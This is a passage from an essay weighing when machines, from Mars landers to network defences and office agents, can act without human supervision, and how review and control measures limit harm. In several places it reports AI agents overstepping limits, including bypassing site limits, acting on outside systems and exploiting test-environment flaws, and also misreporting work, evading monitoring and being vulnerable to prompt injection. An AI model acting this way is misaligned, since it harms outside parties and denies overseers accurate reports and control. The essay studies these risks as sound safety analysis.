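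The real worm slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled many networks. It still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and infected at least 75,000 in all. If an engineer had noticed it after one minute and needed only one more minute to respond, the number of infected computers would have grown from 133 to almost 18,000 in that second minute. Human supervision was therefore too slow to protect the vulnerable computers. Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then this could only relieve the congestion.

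An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, growing from one computer to 75,000 would take ten hours, long enough for people to respond.

Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre. It was unusually easy to filter because it used a network port that few people needed. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if it had used the same port as web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. They concluded that defenders needed software that could detect and stop worms automatically.

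Defenders had seconds to contain the worm once it was loose, but they could have prevented the outbreak by installing a patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier.

### Which tasks outrun people

| Task | Typical deadline | What limits human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering hostile traffic | Seconds | Human reaction time |
| Isolating a computer | Seconds to minutes | Reaction time or cost |
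| Finding and patching flaws | Hours to days | Mostly cost |
| Investigating an intrusion | Days to weeks | Cost |
| Striking back at an attacker | No machine-speed deadline | Cost |

Besides worms, filters deal with floods, in which an attacker directs traffic from many computers at a service until it can no longer answer its users. Cloudflare, which sells protection against floods, said that in September 2025 it blocked one that peaked at 22.2 terabits per second. The flood lasted about 40 seconds, barely enough time for an engineer to open the alert. A filter can expire after a few minutes, which limits the harm if it blocks legitimate users by mistake.

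Isolation means cutting a computer off from the network so that an intruder cannot use it to reach others. CrowdStrike, which sells software that does this, reported that criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move beyond the first computer they entered, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. A team on duty could stop the average intruder but not the fastest. Many organisations have nobody watching at night because of the cost. CrowdStrike profits if customers believe that attacks move too fast for people to stop, so its figures call for some caution.

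False alarms limit how freely software should isolate computers. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 computers, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of setting off a false alarm each day. The software will wrongly isolate about one computer a day. If a real intrusion happens once a month, only about one isolation in 31 will be justified. That may be acceptable for office laptops, which staff can reconnect in minutes, but not for the server that holds a hospital's records. The organisation can let the software isolate laptops automatically and require a person's approval for servers.

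Patching allows more time, partly because defenders can often block access to the flawed part of a program, or take the service offline, while somebody tests a repair.

A filter can stop hostile traffic, which is the urgent part of the defence. Striking back by damaging the computers that send it can wait until people know whose they are. The Slammer worm's traffic came from companies and universities that had failed to install a patch, so an automatic counterattack would have hit the worm's victims. Police sometimes need to seize an attacker's servers before the attacker moves them, but that takes evidence and legal authority, which software cannot produce in seconds.

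### Seven machines in Las Vegas

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge to learn whether software could handle patching without people. It wanted systems that could find flaws, write patches and install them on a network in real time. Seven systems competed for nearly four million dollars in the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *Cyber Grand Challenge*).

The organisers wrote small network services with hidden flaws and gave every system a copy of each. Over 96 rounds, the systems looked for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their competitors', with no human help. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so they could not reward security alone. In each round, a system's score for a service was

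score = availability × security × attack

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if the repaired service failed tests of its normal functions, or if it became more than 5 per cent slower or hungrier for memory.
- Security was 2 if no competitor broke into the service, and 1 if any did.
- Attack ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many competitors' copies the system broke into.

Replacing a service also reduced its availability to zero for one round, to represent downtime. A system that made no attacks therefore earned 2 points a round from a service that nobody broke into. Patching that service lost the system 2 points and gained it nothing. If competitors broke in every round, the service earned 1 point a round. A successful patch then lost the system 1 point in the first round and gained it 1 in every later round, so the system was ahead by the third round.

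Competitors broke into only 20 of the 82 services. Price and colleagues conclude that systems would have scored higher by patching only after a successful attack. Real operators have more reason to patch early, since data theft cannot be undone and a break-in can do far more harm than the loss of half a round's points.

At least two systems badly slowed their own services with faulty repairs. One left a repair in place after receiving a report that it had reduced the service's availability to zero, apparently because its programmers had removed at the last minute the code for responding to such reports. Another system withdrew repairs that worked perfectly. A different program on the same computer had caused a delay by using up the processor, and the system attributed the delay to the repairs.

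One team also planted a fake flaw in its services. The flaw looked real in common analysis tools, but nobody could reach it on the contest's computers. Several opposing systems wasted attacks on it. The same kind of trick could fool an automatic defender that analyses hostile software.

The winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. According to DARPA (2016), it became the first machine invited to compete in the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference, where it finished last against human teams.

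### Real software and language models

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Seven systems analysed real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, with the help of language models. They ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Organisers had planted most of the flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results:

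| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

The 68 per cent is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA's text describes it as a share of those the systems identified. The systems patched about 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found.

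Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the cost figure as the cost of one successful task, which could be a patch, but also a proof that a flaw existed or a judgement on somebody else's bug report. The seven teams spent 359,000 dollars in total, or about 8,300 dollars for each planted flaw that anyone patched. That higher figure is too pessimistic, because the systems duplicated one another's work and also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 25.

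Reliability mattered more than ingenuity. Zhang and colleagues found that the winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after close competitors' systems stopped working. The second- and third-place systems both stopped partway through. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. A system that applied standard techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

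The quality of the patches varied just as much. Of Team Atlanta's patches, 84 per cent were correct, but for two other teams the figures were only 32 and 23 per cent. One team's patches were all correct, though Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws the team patched.

They also tested two simpler AI agents under easier conditions, giving them an input that triggered each flaw. Software checked whether each patched program still compiled, resisted that input and passed its usual tests. Human reviewers then rejected 20 of one agent's 53 passing patches and 26 of the other's 57. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. Others created new faults, and one gave the edges of images the wrong colours.

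Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models are much more capable. Better models should write fewer bad patches, but the automatic checks would still miss many of the bad ones. Two reviewers needed about two person-weeks to check the patches by hand. An organisation that skips that review saves the labour but has to rely on tests that missed dozens of errors.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had used their contest systems to find another 83 flaws by March 2026, when a follow-up prize scheme ended.

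### More flaws than people can check

Finding flaws has since become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can look for flaws in important software. The company also scans open-source projects itself. Its public record, Anthropic (2026), gives these totals for 2 November:

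| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside review, so not every report went through every stage. Still, only about one reported flaw in eight had a known patch.

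*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, from an analysis by the security company VulnCheck. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every released fix that Anthropic knows of, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings between September and November but only 15 more fixes.

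VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in the argument, but it took its numbers from Anthropic's own record. The numbers may make the project look worse than it is, because many reports were recent and the record leaves out flaws that companies found and repaired in their own products. By either count, far more flaws have been found than repaired.

Anthropic says that human review is the bottleneck. If the outside firms spent about seven months on their 6,376 cases, the other 31,590 would take them nearly three years at the same pace. Skipping the review passes the work to the software's maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. The outside firms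 had confirmed 94 per cent of the cases they reviewed, but their count includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer would decline to fix.

Checking a report or a patch takes hours or days. Attacks on a newly found flaw usually leave enough time for this, so human supervision is possible but takes a lot of work. More reviewers, better tests, or models that send fewer doubtful reports would help.

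A researcher who privately reports a software flaw normally gives the maintainer a fixed period to repair it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027. The company reasons that models can now help write fixes, and that if one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It allows exceptions, such as for software in critical infrastructure, which operators may be unable to update within a month.

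Thirty days is still enough time for a person to approve a patch, and users then have to install it. Slammer's victims had not installed a working patch that had been available for months.

### Two defences that did damage

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Somebody released a second worm, Welchia, to fight it. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

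Welchia searched for new computers so aggressively that it clogged networks. It disrupted the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and for several hours the State Department could not use its system for checking visa applicants. The worm's author could not know which computers were safe to restart or which networks could carry the traffic, and no owner had agreed to the repair. The only limit the author had set in advance was a date for the worm to delete itself, which came months after the damage.

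CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to let it update its security software on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent them a file describing new patterns of attack to look for, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was more than a hundred times the number that Slammer is known to have infected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike's investigation traced the crash through these steps:

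1. The new patterns used 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.
2. The software tried to read the missing value from a part of memory that it had no right to use.
3. It ran in the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer.
4. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read it and tests had not exposed the mismatch. A program that checked new files before release also had a fault and passed this one. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all its customers at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, when most of the damage had already been done.

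A gradual release would have limited the harm. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other computers would have gone an extra hour without the new patterns. That delay could matter during an attack as fast as Slammer, but this was a routine update. CrowdStrike has since introduced gradual releases for such files.

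### How much freedom to give a defender

The main reason to use general-purpose agents as defenders is that attackers adapt. A filter matches patterns that people have already described, so an attacker who learns those patterns can avoid them. Attackers also use AI, so they can try variations faster than people can write rules. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws missed by a standard tool that tests programs with huge numbers of varied inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language models' ability to understand code.

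A general model can also connect clues that separate tools would treat as unrelated. Anthropic says one of its models helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A rule that checked each email or payment on its own might have missed the fraud.

In both examples, though, people had time to check. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until an employee reaches the customer, and maintainers can review a patch before releasing it. For the fastest tasks, general reasoning may be too slow. If a language model took ten seconds to analyse Slammer's traffic, the number of infected computers would more than double in that time. A simple filter could drop the traffic almost immediately once it had a pattern to match.

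If an unfamiliar intrusion unfolds within a minute or so, a person would be too slow to stop it, and no prepared rule might fit. A general model might recognise the attack in time. It could be limited to actions such as disconnecting a computer, suspending an account or blocking an address, and people could review and reverse its choice afterwards. SPINE, the planner for search robots, similarly let a language model interpret a situation while restricting what it could do.

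A short list of actions will sometimes be inadequate. If an attacker is exploiting a flaw in a service that a hospital cannot switch off, disconnecting it may do more harm than the attack. An agent that could rewrite the service during the attack might keep it running. But the agent might also break the service, as two systems did to their own services in 2016, and the hospital would have no time to check the new version. A backup service that staff had tested beforehand would be safer, though more expensive.

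Defenders must also read material that attackers control, such as emails, file names and records of network activity. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, and a language model may follow them. The more an agent can do, the more an attacker gains by misleading it. The software that connects agents to other systems gives attackers more ways to attack. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers found dozens of flaws in programs built on a widely used standard for such connections, and that many had no fix yet.

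Attackers can fool narrow defences too, for example by imitating an intrusion so that the software disconnects an important server. But the organisation can work out the worst result in advance, because it knows which computers the software can disconnect. It cannot do this for an agent that can run any command on any machine.

The organisation's network also connects to computers whose owners never agreed to its methods. A computer that appears to be attacking may belong to a clinic whose staff do not know an intruder is using it. General-purpose agents have acted on outside systems without permission during tests, so a written instruction to leave other people's computers alone is weak protection. The organisation can enforce the limit more firmly by giving the agent passwords and network access only for the organisation's own machines.

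## Do these cases justify general-purpose agents?

People accept a Mars lander or a power-line relay that acts alone because the usual alternative is to do without it. A general-purpose agent can pursue many kinds of goal by methods its designers did not list in advance, so it needs a stronger justification. The table compares the main cases with an office agent that answers emails and issues refunds.

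| Case | Why supervision fails | Deadline | Actions allowed | Fallback state | Who bears the harm | Can people intervene later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landing | Signal delay | 7 minutes | Adjust a fixed sequence | Land without avoiding hazards | Owner, scientists | Only if it lands safely |
| Mars rover | Waiting for Earth wastes time | None if it stops | Drive, schedule requested work | Stop and wait | Owner, scientists | Yes, usually within a day |
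| Europa lander (concept) | Delay, Earth often out of view | 30-day battery | 15 basic commands | Poor, since waiting drains the battery | Owner, perhaps life on Europa | Yes, a few dozen times |
| Interstellar probe (proposal) | Delay of over eight years | Hours in a fast flyby | From taking pictures to copying itself | Undecided | Owner, perhaps others | Hardly |
| Vehicle under ice | No link | About a minute to avoid a wall | Follow a script, avoid obstacles | Turn round and drive out | Owner, scientists | Only if it gets out |
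| Search robot in a cave | Rock blocks radio | Minutes | Explore, map, report | Return to radio range | Owner, survivors it misses | Yes, within minutes |
| Jammed attack drone | Jamming | About 20 seconds | Follow one marked target | End the attack | People near the target | No |
| Power-line relay | People react too slowly | A tenth of a second | Open or close a breaker | Line disconnected | The public | Yes, unless failures cascade |
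| Network filter | People react too slowly | Seconds | Block traffic | Block expires | Users | Yes, within minutes |
| Office agent | Cost | About a day | Browse, write, send, spend, run programs | Hold the task in a queue | Customers, strangers | Often, but not after every action |

Every machine in the table that people already use without supervision at the critical moment can take only a few kinds of action. The office agent can take many more, but its deadline leaves plenty of time for a person to check them. The interstellar probe is the only machine that might need many kinds of action and cannot wait for people, and nobody has built one.

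### Surprises, chosen missions and opponents

The main argument for general agents is that designers cannot anticipate every problem. Schiaparelli's rotation sensor stayed at its limit far longer than engineers expected, and the first rock that Perseverance drilled crumbled to powder. A general agent might work out a response to such an event where a narrow machine may have none.

Defenders of narrow machines reply that a simple rule would often have been enough. Schiaparelli's software could have rejected a negative height, and the robot that got stuck in Kentucky could have given up on a blocked path after a few attempts. But this is only a partial answer, because such rules are easy to write after an accident, and preventing the next accident may take a different rule.

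General reasoning also has to be fast enough. It gives a machine something that neither a prepared rule nor a person could provide only if

agent's thinking time < deadline < time for people to answer

No large model could work through a problem in the tenth of a second that a relay has to act. A lander on Europa, however, could wait a day for an answer from Earth. The language model that guided JPL's robot arm chose a digging site within minutes, so a similar system could respond to many surprises on Europa's surface long before Earth could. Faster models will be able to handle problems with shorter deadlines, provided that their answers are also correct.

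The record may make narrow machines look more capable than they are, because people chose missions that suited them. Engineers landed Perseverance where they had a hazard map, and no space agency has approved a robot that would climb down a vent on Enceladus. Perseverance's success is therefore weak evidence about places where nobody can draw such a map, but that doesn't show that a general agent would succeed there. Choosing missions to suit the machine is also a safety measure, though it leaves some science undone.

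The case for general agents is stronger when a system faces human adversaries rather than natural hazards such as ice, because hackers and jamming crews can learn a machine's rules. But a general model could recognise an unfamiliar attack and still be limited, as in network defence, to responses whose worst effects people have already considered.

### Checking a machine without a fixed task

Most of these systems are narrow partly because capable general models did not exist when engineers designed them, so their success can't show that general models would have failed. Engineers have since used such models cautiously. Claude planned routes for the Perseverance rover, but people on Earth checked them first, and the search-robot planner SPINE chose from a short list of behaviours.

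Checking is harder for a general agent because it needs a specification. Engineers can test whether a lander touches down below a certain speed, but "do what the user wants, sensibly" gives them no such measure. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can correctly label every possible agent safe or unsafe. The proof constructs an agent to defeat whichever checker somebody proposes:

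1. The agent runs the checker on its own program.
2. If the checker answers "safe", the agent requests a dangerous action.
3. If the checker answers "unsafe", the agent requests a harmless one.

The checker is wrong about this agent whatever it answers. Engineers might respond by checking only a small collection of agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* objects that they would then need to determine which agents the checker works for, which is essentially the same problem. The objection is strong when engineers are given a finished agent to inspect, but weaker when they build the machine themselves, because they can design it to be checkable, for instance by giving it a fixed list of actions and no way to run new programs.

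Tests can fill some of the gap, but only if they resemble real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false.

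The models did better in real work, which is somewhat reassuring. But a gap in either direction means testers cannot simply apply the 3/n rule to their results.

Supporters of general agents can point out that nobody verifies people either. Airlines train and examine pilots, then rely on them to handle situations that no manual covers. However, a pilot who misunderstands an instruction endangers one aircraft, while the same error can occur in every copy of a model. CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers by sending them all the same faulty file.

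Critics also say that nobody could correct a general agent's error in time. The same is true of narrow machines, as Schiaparelli's crash showed, but people can usually work out the worst a narrow machine could do before they switch it on.

### Mitchell and colleagues' argument

Mitchell and colleagues base their case against fully autonomous agents on a review of products and research. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how they changed as people gave up more control. Risks to safety, security and privacy grew with autonomy. For values such as efficiency, more autonomy brought both more benefit and more risk.

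Control over code is central to Mitchell and colleagues' argument. As long as developers decide what code an agent can use, they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create a security breach the developers never foresaw. The researchers also worry that several harmless-looking steps could combine into a harmful result.

In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The example supports human checks when there are minutes to make them, but it is a poor guide to cases with less time. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller's order made a collision more likely.

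Mitchell and colleagues make no exception for machines that people cannot reach. They want people always to keep some control, and call access to an agent's environment essential so that somebody can say no. A Mars lander does not meet that condition during its descent, although it is not fully autonomous by their definition. A probe at Proxima Centauri that wrote and ran its own software beyond preset constraints would be fully autonomous as well as out of reach, so their position implies that people should not build one.

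*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same side. Mitchell and colleagues discuss opposing writers who think complete agents could improve our understanding of human intelligence or make up for human irrationality. They also cite Totschnig, who argued in 2020 that an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level abilities, would be fully autonomous. Supporters of building one hope it would help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. None of these opposing views depends on the machine being out of human reach.

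They report no clear benefit from full autonomy, yet their appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit. Their conclusion makes more sense as a judgement that such benefits don't justify the risks.

They also use two different criteria. Their definition requires an agent to go beyond constraints people set in advance, but their table of levels requires only that it create and run new code. A programming assistant confined to a sealed test computer meets the table's criterion but arguably not the definition's. The difference matters for a distant machine because engineers might let it write programs while using separate hardware to limit what those programs can do.

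### Broad competence without broad authority

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can limit an AI system's task without limiting its knowledge. He describes advanced AI as a set of services that perform tasks, with agents as only one kind of service. A translation service, for example, may need wide knowledge of the world to understand a text, but its job is only to produce that text in another language. Drexler accepts that services also carry serious risks, including making dangerous agents easier to build.

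Separate services could run a probe within the solar system. Deep Space 1 divided its work among three programs. A Europa lander could use one general model to judge samples and another to diagnose faults, while ordinary software decided which commands each model could issue.

An interstellar probe might also need services that nobody anticipated before launch. In Drexler's account, developing new services is itself a service, guided by concrete human goals. The probe would have to carry those goals, and people could not correct a misunderstanding of them for years.

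*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a capable system that is not an agent. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and a means of acting in the world, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities.

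One part of Scientist AI would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions. If two theories fitted the evidence equally well, the system would give weight to both. That could have helped Schiaparelli, whose designers assumed the radar was wrong whenever it disagreed with the motion sensors.

A machine that only estimates probabilities cannot run a probe by itself. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn such a machine into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. They think narrow agents may be safe enough to operate if people restrict their abilities and actions to a single field, such as driving, and suggest Scientist AI as an extra check on these agents.

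Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design. Ordinary code that people can inspect proposes actions, and the predictor estimates the chance p that each would cause a specified harm. The code blocks an action if

log-odds of harm from acting − log-odds of harm from abstaining > α

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and people choose the limit α. Suppose acting has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm and abstaining has a 1 per cent chance. The log-odds differ by about 1.65, so setting α to 1 would block the action and could trigger a safe fallback.

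The comparison with abstaining would be useful during a landing, when doing nothing is dangerous. If designers count a crash as a harm, abstaining might carry a 99 per cent chance of harm and firing the engines a 20 per cent chance. The difference in log-odds is about −6, so the code allows the engines to fire.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes how the same kind of guardrail could send a doubtful action to a person for approval. A lander in mid-descent could not do this, so its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do in doubtful cases.

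The proposal has a larger gap when it comes to unfamiliar places. The formal argument by Bengio and colleagues covers hidden goals but not mistakes caused by a lack of data, and explorers send probes to places precisely because they lack data about them. The design is also incomplete, since it sets requirements for preparing the training data but doesn't provide a finished method.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that, in some situations, the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. It also argues that Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful agent. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, but if the guardrail has similar abilities to the agent, it is unclear why anybody would use the untrusted agent.

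These objections are less damaging for a machine with a short list of physical actions, because the guardrail has far less to check. But even the Europa lander's 15 commands allow 15^10, or about 577 billion, different ten-step sequences. Designers therefore also need to limit a sequence's total effect, for example by setting a maximum number of samples or reserving energy for the final transmission.

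A short list can also allow a great deal. Permission to run any program is a single entry, but on a connected computer it includes almost everything else.

### When isolation limits harm

A machine that is far from help may also be far from anyone it could hurt. Nobody on Earth could step in if Dragonfly made a bad decision while flying on Titan, but a crash there would endanger no people. The main harm such a distant machine could still do is to contaminate places that might support life.

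Losing contact with the operator does not by itself protect people from an autonomous system. A jammed drone can still be close to people on the ground, and an unsupervised agent on a shared network can reach thousands of strangers' computers within seconds.

General agents have already caused problems of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's agents acting on other organisations' systems in ways they should not have, with minimal real-world impact. The comparison with probes has limits, because the paper gives selected examples rather than a failure rate, and the agents could reach systems that no probe can. Narrow machines can also go astray, as the Navy's Fire Scout did when it flew towards Washington.

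*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This partly isolates the agents, as distance isolates a probe, but people can misconfigure software barriers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's models had used several such mistakes in its test environments, though none led to a break-in outside. Isolation also makes an office agent much less useful, since the agent has to reach customers and suppliers to do its job.

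### From a probe to an office

Engineers let a lander descend unsupervised because they have no way to supervise it, and they spend years on simulations, tests and stored limits to make up for that. An employer who lets an office agent answer emails without review to save money has not necessarily done any of that work, so the lander's success does not justify leaving the agent unsupervised.

The employer can also have someone review the same agent's work, so the decision depends on what review costs and how much harm it prevents. Checking all 500 of the agent's daily drafts takes a little over four hours and costs about 125 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. If 2 per cent of the drafts contain a serious error and the reviewer catches half of those, review prevents five errors a day. Review is worth the money if those errors would have caused more than 25 dollars of harm each, on average. The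 employer may still decide against it, because customers bear much of the harm while the employer pays for the review.

The weaknesses of routine review are a better argument than space probes for letting office agents work unsupervised. Review may add little safety if the reviewer starts approving everything, as Feng and colleagues fear. The reviewer may also occasionally spoil a correct reply. CSIRO's search robots hardly needed their operator in routine conditions.

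The argument is sound for brief, uniform checks. But CSIRO's operator helped where the software tended to fail, so an employer can direct people's attention to similar cases. If 20 refunds a day exceed a set amount, a person could review them all in 40 minutes, at two minutes each. A hard limit on the agent's spending works even when nobody is watching.

Software can identify some of the cases that need a person's attention. Anthropic uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise certain behaviour, to detect attempts to break out of its test environments. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts somebody. A similar system could monitor an office agent, though it would miss some errors.

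Reviewers should check the work itself, because an agent's summary can be false. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with agents that write software. In about 2 per cent of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success, and in a similar share it severely evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A manager who read only that report would have approved the work. The rate may be different for office work.

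Checking a random sample of drafts can show whether less review is safe. If a person carefully checks 25 of the day's 500 drafts, and 10 per cent of drafts have a serious error, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. If the error rate is 2 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent on the first day and 92 per cent over five days.

If the reviewer checked 25 drafts a day for 20 working days and found no serious errors, the 3/n rule would put the serious-error rate below about 0.6 per cent. That would be evidence for reducing routine review of this kind of work, at least until the model or the agent's permissions change.
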